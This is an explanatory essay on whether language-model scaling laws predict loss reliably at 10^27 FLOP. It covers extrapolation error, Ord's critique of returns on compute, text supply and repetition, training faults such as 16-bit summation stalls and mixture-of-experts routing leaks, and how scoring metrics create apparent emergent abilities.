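Hoffmann's fixed-budget runs ended at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and 10^27 is 330,000 times as much. It is also 1,700 times the compute used for Chinchilla, which tested the law's recommendations at a larger scale. Few published tests of a scaling law extrapolate nearly that far. One of the best is in particle physics, where *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's kind of law to small runs, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

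An error of 0.66% is small by most standards, but at a loss of 1.8 nats it is 0.012 nats, between a third and three-fifths of the fall that the formulas predict. Errors on language data can be larger. When *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted formulas to Hoffmann's runs up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones, the average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a curved formula. At a loss of 2 nats, those are errors of 0.027 and 0.016 nats, for models at most about four times as large as the largest in the fit. Some of this error cancels in the predicted difference between two budgets, since a formula that is too low at 10^26 FLOP is probably too low at 10^27 as well.

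In other comparisons, accuracy depended on the formula and on the runs used to fit it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters and used them to predict the loss of runs with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's for 50%. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two formulas and predicts loss more accurately than Hoffmann's alone. Its advantage is small for predictions far beyond the fitted runs when those runs cover a full grid of model and data sizes, but with a sparser set of runs its error is less than a sixth of Hoffmann's.

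An error in the exponent also matters more the further the fit is extrapolated, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the exponent for compute is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by 14% after a 330,000-fold increase in compute. Estimating the loss floor from the same runs adds uncertainty, because a slightly higher floor with a steeper slope can fit small models just as well as a lower floor with a gentler slope.

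All of this assumes that the slope stays the same. Caballero and colleagues propose a formula in which it can change. With one change, or "break", it is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another score, x is the quantity the developer increases, and a is the floor. Well before the break at d, the last factor is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with slope c₀. Well after it, the slope is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

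The loss curve shows almost no sign of a sharp break before it happens. If c₁ = 0.1 and the break is gradual, with f = 1, the last factor already lowers the reducible loss by 1% at one-tenth of the scale where the break occurs. That is about 0.001 nats at 10^26 FLOP, which careful measurement might detect. If f = 0.1, the reduction is only about one part in a trillion. Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they taught a model to add four-digit numbers. The break came at around 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only when their data extended to at least 720 examples.

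Their formula gave the best predictions for 75% of the language tasks they tried, but its advantage on pretraining loss was small. For one of the five language models, an ordinary power law with a floor did better. So there is little sign of sharp breaks in the loss itself at the scales they studied, though breaks are more common in scores on particular tasks.

Even an abrupt change in the scaling law's slope at 10^26 FLOP would change the loss at 10^27 only slightly. With the published constants, the predicted loss at 10^27 is 1.77. Halving the slope after 10^26 raises it to 1.78, and doubling the slope lowers it to 1.74. A developer who saw 1.78 couldn't easily tell whether the slope had changed or the irreducible loss was a little higher than expected.

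A large developer that has already trained models with close to 10^26 FLOP on similar data can fit its own scaling law to them and extrapolate by a factor of ten or so, much less than these public fits require. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even among models of a few million parameters, so small runs can supply the rest of the curve. But if the developer changes its data or training method between runs, the earlier fit only partly applies.

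### Is the predicted fall a good bargain?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws describe a bad return on compute. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, as Kaplan's exponent implies, halving it takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

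He next compares this with what computer scientists regard as practical, and calls the laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above three in mind. By that standard, a 20th power is hopeless. He thinks people miss this because the famous graphs have logarithmic axes, on which compute spans many orders of magnitude while the loss changes by about half of one. By the estimates he cites, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year but don't change the exponent.

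The arithmetic is right, but total loss is a poor measure of the return on compute because it includes the irreducible part. Kaplan and colleagues had already described this problem with a thought experiment. Adding a string of random tokens to every text raises the loss by a constant that no amount of training can remove. The models are as good as before, yet each tenfold increase in compute now reduces the loss by a smaller percentage. Kaplan and colleagues suggested looking at how far the loss is above its irreducible part instead.

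Under Hoffmann's law, a loss of 1.80 cannot be halved, because the floor is 1.69. Halving the reducible part, which is the loss above that floor, takes about 90 times the compute with the printed constants and about 50 times with Besiroglu's. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and he agrees that both were perceptible leaps. By the formula, each leap roughly halved the reducible loss, though this is idealised because GPT-3 trained on far too few tokens for its size. A tenfold increase in compute is a little over half of such a leap on a logarithmic scale.

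Total loss in Hoffmann's results falls more slowly than a power law in compute, so its curve bends upwards on logarithmic axes. Ord also argues that this makes things worse, but a floor produces the same bend, and in Hoffmann's fitted formula the line is straight once the floor is subtracted.

The floor also supports Ord's side in one respect. With Besiroglu's constants, only 0.042 nats of reducible loss remain at 10^27 FLOP, and the next tenfold increase in compute would remove just 0.014. If ability depended on the number of nats removed, each tenfold increase would bring a smaller gain than the last, and the gains would soon run out. The case for larger runs therefore depends on the further claim that a small fall in loss near the floor can improve ability as much as a large fall far above it.

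This seems possible because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or don't matter much. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a proof is correct, and that a larger model raises its probability from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1000, or 0.0022 nats. The smallest predicted gain, 0.021 nats, would be enough for the same improvement on more than nine tokens in every thousand. Kaplan and colleagues made the same point with the phrase "more is different," comparing the loss to the economy, which also grows smoothly and whose growth rate doesn't show which inventions lie behind it.

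But the same 0.021 nats could come from slightly better guesses at surnames, dates and page layouts. The scaling law predicts only the average loss, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher provides one hint. Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower by 0.056 nats with Hoffmann's printed constants and by 0.026 with Besiroglu's, and both differences are somewhat larger than the predicted fall from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, which is a substantial improvement but hardly a transformation, and both models were much further from the loss floor.

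Ord accepts that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its accuracy, and that a company might rationally pay for very inefficient scaling if the result could do a large share of human work. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work, "logical compute", whose price depends on chips, software and algorithms. Diminishing returns are bearable as long as that price keeps falling. This explains why developers may not care about the exponent, even if Ord is right that better algorithms don't change it. At the rates he cites, with compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months.

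It is harder to establish whether value keeps pace. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the researcher Ben West asked about OpenAI graphs in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue, because that would require revenue to rise in exact proportion to compute despite changes in competition, prices and training methods. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

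Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, so a loss of 1.86 at 10^27 FLOP would not contradict his forecast, which is about usefulness. In February 2026 he expected compute scaling to drive AI progress about half as strongly as it had since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

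## What could keep a run from reaching its predicted loss

A scaling law's forecast depends on the developer having as much fresh text as the formula calls for, and on the training program working the same way on 100,000 chips as it did on a hundred. Both conditions are harder to meet at 10^27 FLOP. The shortage of text looks manageable at that size, since most designs need no more than about two passes over the good public text, and a second pass is almost as useful as fresh text. Faults in the training itself are a more serious threat. A fault that wastes half of the compute may raise the final loss by only 0.005 nats, which is within the error of good forecasts, so the developer could miss it.

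### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that the public web holds 510 trillion tokens of text. They base this on Google's index, which they estimate has about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and on about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. From other researchers' experiments with filters, they conclude that developers can usefully train on only 10 to 40% of this text once they have removed duplicates. They then multiply by three to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times, and get an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens.

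Taking the middle of each range (a fifth of the text usable, about four passes), the 400 trillion tokens are about 100 trillion tokens of unique text, each counted four times.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the effective stock would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, fifty times 10^27, and their median forecast is that developers will reach that point in 2028. But the calculation assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that suits dense models. Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which need more text.

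### Why mixture-of-experts models need more tokens

In Hoffmann's formula, a model's limited size adds A/N^α to its loss, where N is its number of parameters. Adding experts shrinks this term without adding compute per token. If a mixture-of-experts model predicts as well as a dense model with k times as many parameters as it uses for each token, the term becomes A/(kN)^α, where N counts only the parameters in use (the active ones). Because this term is smaller, the next FLOP lowers the loss more if the developer uses it to train on more text. The best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by a factor of k^(2α/(α + β)), which is close to k because α and β are nearly equal. If k is 3, a dense model's 40 tokens per parameter become 120 per active parameter, the ratio that Nesov used before Anthropic's disclosure.

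Each expert also trains on only part of the text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 35 billion of them per token. According to *MAI-1*, a reference page on Microsoft's models, the model has 512 experts and sends each token to eight. An average expert therefore trained on one sixty-fourth of the 30 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, or about half a trillion.

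Training on 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter is close to compute-optimal for Microsoft's designs, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a reader's notes in Chinese on the technical report. Microsoft used about 960, counting a later stage of 3.55 trillion tokens, presumably because it wanted a small active model that would be cheap to run.

The table applies several ratios to a run of 10^27 FLOP. The last column gives the compute at which a single run would use up the effective stock.

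| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed at 10^27 FLOP | Passes over 100 trillion tokens | FLOP at which a run needs 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 trillion | 0.6 | 4.8 × 10^28 |
| 60 | 100 trillion | 1.0 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| 120 | 141 trillion | 1.4 | 8.0 × 10^27 |
| 200 | 183 trillion | 1.8 | 4.8 × 10^27 |

At Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per parameter, text runs short at about 8 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^28. That is only a little above the 6 × 10^27 FLOP he had expected a leading model to use in 2027, a run that would need about 350 trillion tokens. A run of 10^27 FLOP is well below this limit, but it already needs more than one pass over the usable text.

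These figures could be off by a factor of several because the estimate of the web's size has a wide range. The lowest values are unlikely. If the web held 130 trillion tokens and a tenth were usable, that would leave 13 trillion, but Microsoft found 30 trillion, although its total also includes books, code and licensed material. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, at 3,100 trillion tokens. They put the web's images at the equivalent of another 300 trillion and its video at 1,350 trillion. Developers can't get at much of the unindexed text, and it is unclear how much images and video would help a model predict text.

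### What repetition costs

The usual reference on repeated text was for some time a 2023 law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. It converts repeated tokens into the number of fresh tokens that would have done as much good:

D′ = U + cU(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/c))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes over them (epochs), and c is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, only slightly less than if no text were repeated. Each further pass adds less, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16U fresh tokens.

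By this law, repetition would hardly affect a run of 10^27 FLOP. In a pessimistic case, the run needs 141 trillion tokens but only 50 trillion are usable, so the developer makes 2.8 passes over them. This is equivalent to training on 136 trillion fresh tokens. With Besiroglu's constants, the shortfall of 5 trillion adds about 0.0002 nats to the loss, a hundredth of the reduction that the formula predicts from the tenfold increase in compute.

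Muennighoff's law can't be right for large numbers of passes, because it implies that another pass always helps. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues added a term for this in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026):

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

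The first three terms are Hoffmann's, with UR, the total number of tokens seen, in place of D. The fourth term is zero for a single pass. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the stock of text grows. Beyond a certain level of compute, a developer with a fixed stock of text therefore does better to train a larger model for fewer passes.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that, for a stock of 100 million tokens, this formula gives the lowest loss at around 10^18 FLOP, and using more compute gives a worse model. They trace the problem partly to weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorising. Lovelace's team kept it fixed across model sizes and numbers of passes. Baron's team searched for the best value in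 110 combinations of stock (U), model size (N) and passes (R), and found that it scales as U^−0.87 · N^0.40 · R^0.66. Doubling the number of passes, for example, calls for 58% more weight decay.

Their other remedy is to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions, so that some of the errors cancel. Such a group is an ensemble. With M models in it, the law gains a fifth term:

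L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν · U^ε · R^ρ) · (1 − 1/M)^μ

The new term is zero for one model. If μ is close to 1, as a simple averaging argument suggests, two models get half of the possible gain and four get three-quarters. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's loss never fell below 3.35 nats, which it reached at 10^19 FLOP. Baron's recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found a similar benefit with the same number of tokens, and its ensembles of four had losses about 0.15 nats lower than single models.

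Gains of that size would be very large at the frontier, where the next tenfold increase in compute should lower loss by 0.02 or 0.03 nats. But Baron's models had far less text relative to their compute than any run of 10^27 FLOP would have. At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 100 million tokens suits a run of 3 × 10^15 FLOP, and Baron's team used up to 33,000 times that much compute. The same rule matches 100 trillion tokens with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would not use them all.

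Baron and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that a second model is worth training once compute exceeds 1.4 × 10^4 · U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of different tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, that is about 6 × 10^30. At 10^27, an ensemble would be worth training only for a developer with roughly 1 trillion different tokens or fewer. The rule comes from experiments with 25 to 400 million tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates nearly as far in the other direction, to a case where compute is plentiful relative to text. It applies the law to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, and gets an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's rule would give. That may one day be the way to use far more compute than there is text for, but it is little help in planning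 the next run.

Larger models may also tolerate less repetition of data than smaller ones. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* found that the best number of passes falls by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase in model size and by a factor of 1.4 for each tenfold increase in data. A limit of four or five passes, based on tests of small models, could therefore be too high for a model with a trillion active parameters, though one or two passes still look safe.

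A change in the quality of the text is probably a bigger risk than repetition. Ten times the compute calls for about three times as many tokens, and a developer that has already used the best 45 trillion must make up the difference with text it used to filter out, repeated text, or text written by other models. A scaling law fitted to the earlier mixture no longer quite applies. Developers differ on whether to use model-written text. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* reports from the model card that Microsoft used no such text in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove it from the data it had collected. Kaplan lists synthetic data among the main uses of compute in AI development. Neither example shows that synthetic text could replace 100 trillion fresh tokens.

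### Sums that stop growing

Unlike a shortage of text, which is easy to foresee, some faults in the training program appear only when the run is large, and the loss may keep falling despite them. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes several in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, based on a conversation with someone he doesn't name. In *What I learned this week*, the post that carried the notes, he warns that they are very rough and contain mistakes. The mechanisms are easy to check, but his claims about particular companies are hearsay.

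The simplest fault is a rounding error. In a large run, each chip uses its share of the batch to compute gradients, which are proposed changes to every parameter. The chips add up their gradients before the parameters are updated. If they add them in 16-bit numbers, a long sum can stop growing because each new term is too small to change the rounded total.

The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 11 binary digits, so the numbers it can represent are 1 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, and 2 apart just above 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, but FP16 can't represent that number, so the result rounds back to 2,048. Adding ten thousand ones, one at a time, therefore gives 2,048. (Patel's notes put the stall at 1,024, which is one doubling too early.) The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only eight binary digits, so the sum stalls at 256.

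Real gradients differ in size and sign, and chips usually add them in groups, so the error is rarely this bad. But it gets worse with the number of terms, so a test on 100 chips can look perfect while a run on 10,000 goes wrong. The sum is also biased, because small contributions disappear whenever the running total is large, so the errors don't average out as random ones would. The usual remedy is to keep the running total in 32-bit numbers, where adding ones works up to about 16.8 million. Patel heard that a bug of this kind slowed the original training of GPT-4 at the start.

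Formats with even fewer digits can also make training unstable. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, a Harvard study, trained nearly 1,000 language models in formats where small blocks of low-precision numbers share a common scale. The loss jumped unpredictably, particularly in the larger runs. The study attributes the jumps to rounding that multiplies the gradients by a slightly wrong factor. This rounding happens in a few sensitive places, mainly the parameters that rescale each token's numbers between layers. According to a summary by Harvard's Kempner Institute, every combination of formats eventually became unstable, especially when larger models trained for longer.

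The largest of these runs used 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, a twenty-millionth of 10^27, so the results can't show how often a frontier run would fail. Microsoft wrote its own 8-bit multiplication routines for MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, and completed a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Low precision can evidently work at large scale if engineers choose carefully where to use it. But 8-bit arithmetic halves the time needed for 10^27 FLOP, so developers have a strong reason to accept some risk and use it widely.

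### Routing that lets later tokens in

A second fault affects mixture-of-experts models. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and if one expert receives too many tokens, the other chips sit idle until its chip finishes. One way to even out the load is to assign each expert the tokens that score highest for it, until it reaches its capacity.

Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a passage of eight. Whether it takes the third token may depend on the scores of the fourth to eighth. The activations from which the model predicts the fourth token then contain some information about later tokens. Training favours anything that lowers the loss, so the model can learn to use this information. But it isn't available when the model writes for a user, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

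A similar leak occurs when each token chooses its own experts but a full expert drops its lowest-scoring tokens, because a later token can then push out an earlier one. Patel repeats rumours that the first kind of leak explains why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, and that Google had trouble with the second in Gemini 2 Pro.

Patel admits he doesn't fully understand why such a small deviation should matter so much. Part of the reason may be that the gains at stake are also small. A hint worth 0.02 nats would improve the training loss about as much as ten times the compute but do nothing for users, so a developer could mistake the fault for a success. A simple test is to change the end of a passage and check that the predictions at the beginning stay the same. Another option is to never drop tokens and accept the uneven load, which Microsoft's training software supports.

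### Chips that fail

Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* explains why one broken machine can stop thousands. At the end of each step, all machines must exchange gradients. If one is missing, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the whole job shuts down. Engineers restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and lose all the work done since it was saved.

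Meta published a log of such failures for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every three hours and one per 51,000 chip-hours. It traced about 78% of them to hardware. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reported one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours for Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model family, and one per 54,000 after further repairs. The rate per chip has barely changed, although each newer chip does more work in an hour.

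More chips therefore mean more frequent interruptions. At one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 28 minutes, or about 5,900 times in the 116 days that 10^27 FLOP would take on Blackwell Ultra chips in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer saves a checkpoint every five minutes, each interruption destroys two and a half minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another ten minutes, interruptions would waste about 7% of the time at Llama 3's rate of one every three hours, and 45% at one every 28 minutes. Cutting the restart to two minutes would reduce that 45% to 16%.

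Developers have therefore worked on recovery. In Google's small demonstration, training resumed less than two minutes after a machine failed, without a full restart. Meta runs 64 of the 72 chips in each group and keeps eight in reserve, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. It also trains several copies of the model in parallel, so that a failure delays only one of them. OpenAI and Microsoft use a network that spreads each message over many paths and routes around broken ones. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026) reports that this network lets training continue through many failures that would once have stopped it.

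Engineers call the share of time that goes into useful training "goodput". It was above 85% in pretraining Muse Wonder and 90% for MAI-Base-1, which trained on about 8,000 chips. At 85%, the 116-day run would take 136 days. The extra time is expensive, but it doesn't raise the final loss, because the run resumes from an undamaged saved copy of the model.

The exception is a chip that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta's log lists six interruptions from this cause, one per 3.5 million chip-hours. A run of 100,000 chips for 116 days takes 280 million chip-hours, so at the same rate it would have about 80, not counting errors that nobody notices. Microsoft's software can repeat any stretch of training and get the same result to the last bit. This makes such errors easier to find, because if a repeat on other chips gives a different result, one of the chips is faulty.

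### Is there a fixed list of faults?

Patel asks whether a developer can ever finish solving such problems. He compares them to the causes of death in old age, since some researchers believe there are only about five and that curing them all would cure ageing. If training runs also fail in about five ways, a developer that has dealt with each can expect smooth progress afterwards. The person he spoke to thought new faults would keep appearing at each new scale, because numerical errors alone can take so many forms.

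Recent runs give some support to the more hopeful view. *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, 2026), published in October, describes the company's next base model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion per token. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips in 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), and reports that it beat the open-weight models it was compared with in internal tests. Within months of its previous report, Microsoft had roughly doubled the number of chips and more than doubled the active parameters. A long hunt for an unknown bug would hardly have fitted into a 38-day run.

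But MAI-Base-2's training run used only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one-twentieth of 10^27, assuming it ran at 40% of peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Even that estimate may be too high, because it would imply about 110 trillion training tokens. Finishing on time also doesn't rule out a stalled sum or a small leak, since neither would have stopped the run.

When Meta began to use Prometheus, its new cluster, it had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, ServerNews reports. A year later it had about 11. (That is still more than twice the rate on the Muse Wonder runs, so the two figures probably measure different things.) Engineers can evidently fix most of a new cluster's faults within a year. But Prometheus started with many faults even though Meta had trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips two years earlier. A major cause was the new hardware, which links chips in groups of 72 instead of eight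 and has more than 600,000 connections that can degrade.

Many of the new faults seem to come from the changes developers make to scale up, more than from scale itself. New chips, shorter number formats and larger sets of experts each introduce their own faults. A first run above 10^27 FLOP is likely to combine several of these changes, so it will probably have at least one fault that its developer hasn't seen before. Developers also adopt many small improvements to the training method after testing each on small models. Patel's contact stressed discipline in adopting them, because each can carry a slight bias and the biases add up.

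The final loss can't reveal such problems because it can't be predicted precisely enough. With Besiroglu's constants, a run of 10^27 FLOP that ends 0.005 nats above its predicted loss only matches a faultless run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But 0.005 nats is 0.26% of the loss, which was the average error in the particle physics test of a scaling law, and that test extrapolated by a factor of only about 100. A developer couldn't tell whether half of its compute had been wasted or its forecast had been slightly optimistic.

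Developers would therefore need other evidence that no new kinds of fault remain. A developer would have to take several large steps in a row, across at least one change of chips, and hit its forecast each time. It would also check the parts separately at full size, for instance by recomputing some gradients in 32-bit numbers and altering the ends of passages to look for leaks. Any faults it still found would be of known kinds, and engineers could reproduce them on small models. The public record falls far short of this standard, and it is biased towards success because companies describe the runs that worked, while failures are known mostly through rumour. Until there is better evidence, a forecast for 10^27 FLOP should allow more room above the predicted loss than below it, since nearly all of these faults make the model worse.

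## What counts as a step change

If a 10^27 FLOP run lowers the loss by the predicted two or three hundredths of a nat, and the new model solves problems that its predecessor could not, the developer will probably call this a step change. But the term has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Many of the sudden jumps that researchers have published depend heavily on how they scored the tasks, but some are harder to explain that way. The size of a jump helps to tell them apart. If a model's errors on a task shrink only as fast as the reducible loss, ten times the compute raises its success rate by at most about 13 percentage points, however many steps the task has, so a much larger rise needs another explanation.

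### Four meanings of the term

A jump with compute is a gain much larger than the trend among smaller models would predict. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks of different sizes on a mixture of 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle had a rough size threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. These jumps were step changes only in this sense. The team trained all the networks for a single paper, so there was no trend over time to break. Its theory had also predicted the jumps, and the puzzles have no practical use.

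A jump in time is a gain larger than the trend over time would give, and it can happen even if ability rises smoothly with compute. For example, the record for training compute did not change for over a year before Grok 3 raised it about ninefold. If benchmark scores depended only on compute, the top score would also have stayed flat and then jumped, and anyone who knew the size of Grok 3's run could have predicted the jump.

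A surprise is an ability that nobody foresaw, and it need not be large or sudden. Published curves suggested that only the largest GPT-3 model could add four-digit numbers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested the smaller models on many more problems and found that all of them did better than chance, with accuracy rising smoothly with size. The smaller models already had this ability, at a level far too low to be useful, and it surprised only people who had relied on the published curves.

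The last meaning is a smooth gain that crosses a practical threshold. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short period. GPT-3 crossed such a threshold on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, when it beat the best systems trained specifically for the task. Its scores lay on a smooth, predictable curve, but the result helped move researchers from specialised models to general ones.

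### Abilities that appear with scale

The TriviaQA example comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), whose terms the modern debate uses. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against training compute, an emergent ability looks like a flat line at the level of guessing, followed by a steep rise.

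Arithmetic is one of their clearest cases. The test, from a collection of more than 200 tests called BIG-Bench, covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then scores jump at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter model. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, shows the same kind of curve, but its scores rise only at about 10^23 FLOP. For GPT-3, addition and subtraction with four or five digits emerge only at 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

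The other case is Word in Context, a test in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets half of the answers right, and neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better, even at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought the cause might be its design, in which the model reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM had the same design, but its version with 540 billion parameters scored well above chance. That version used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the 3 × 10^23 used by the version with 62 billion, which is close to the tenfold step from 10^26 to 10^27. The result was both a jump with compute and a surprise, since GPT-3's developers had expected to need a different kind of model.

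That gap also weakens the evidence. PaLM came in only three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, so a curve through them can't show whether the rise between two sizes was abrupt or gradual. Jason Wei, the lead author, accepts this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where he says nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random and one with 1,000,001 to get 90% right. He counts an ability as emergent if the rise can't be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

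The amount of compute at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and changes in model design as likely reasons. A jump in ability between models from different developers or years may therefore have little to do with compute.

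### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer's team argues that most of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). But if the task needs L tokens and the scorer gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly

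accuracy = p^L

and that curve is flat for a long time before it turns steeply upwards. If the scorer counts mistakes instead, the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls in step with the error per token. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the accuracy from 3% to 59%, while the number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. If a model has a 0.3 chance of getting each digit right, it gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, and it will score zero on a 100-question test almost four times in five.

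Schaeffer and colleagues checked both ideas on four models of the GPT-3 family, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, where the whole answer must be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Under a count of the edits needed to correct each answer, it improved steadily with size. With a larger test set, even exact match gave every model a score above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts. (The formula also explains why four- and five-digit sums came later than three-digit ones in Wei's list.)

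"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of the cases on a hand-made list of emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option gets the highest probability. A model that raises the correct option from 10% to 45% still scores zero if a wrong option has 50%, but it can score a full point after gaining a few more percentage points. When the paper rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps it examined disappeared.

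"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also produced jumps on purpose, by changing the metric. In one experiment, small networks learned to compress and restore photographs. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but an "emergent" ability appeared when the metric counted only photographs restored to within a fixed error.

Chance can also produce false jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and combining them with about 40 metrics and about ten model families gives roughly 88,000 curves. Anyone who searches that many curves for a sudden rise will find a few that are due to noise alone.

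Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models whose scores were flat on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. But they thought the metric only partly explained emergence, because it doesn't account for why the steps of a solution improve when they do. Schaeffer's paper is more modest than its title suggests. It says that large models may well have emergent abilities, but that some of the published ones appear to be products of the analysis.

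### A task of 50 steps

The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which one mistake spoils the result, such as a proof, a program or a series of commands on a computer. Take a task of 50 steps, each with the same chance of success and independent of the others:

| Success per step | Steps right on average | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
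| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

The model improves by a tenth on the measure in the middle column and more than a hundredfold on the measure in the last, where it goes from almost never finishing to usually finishing. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites earlier work showing the same effect for any ability that combines several smoothly improving skills, because the chances of success at each skill are multiplied together.

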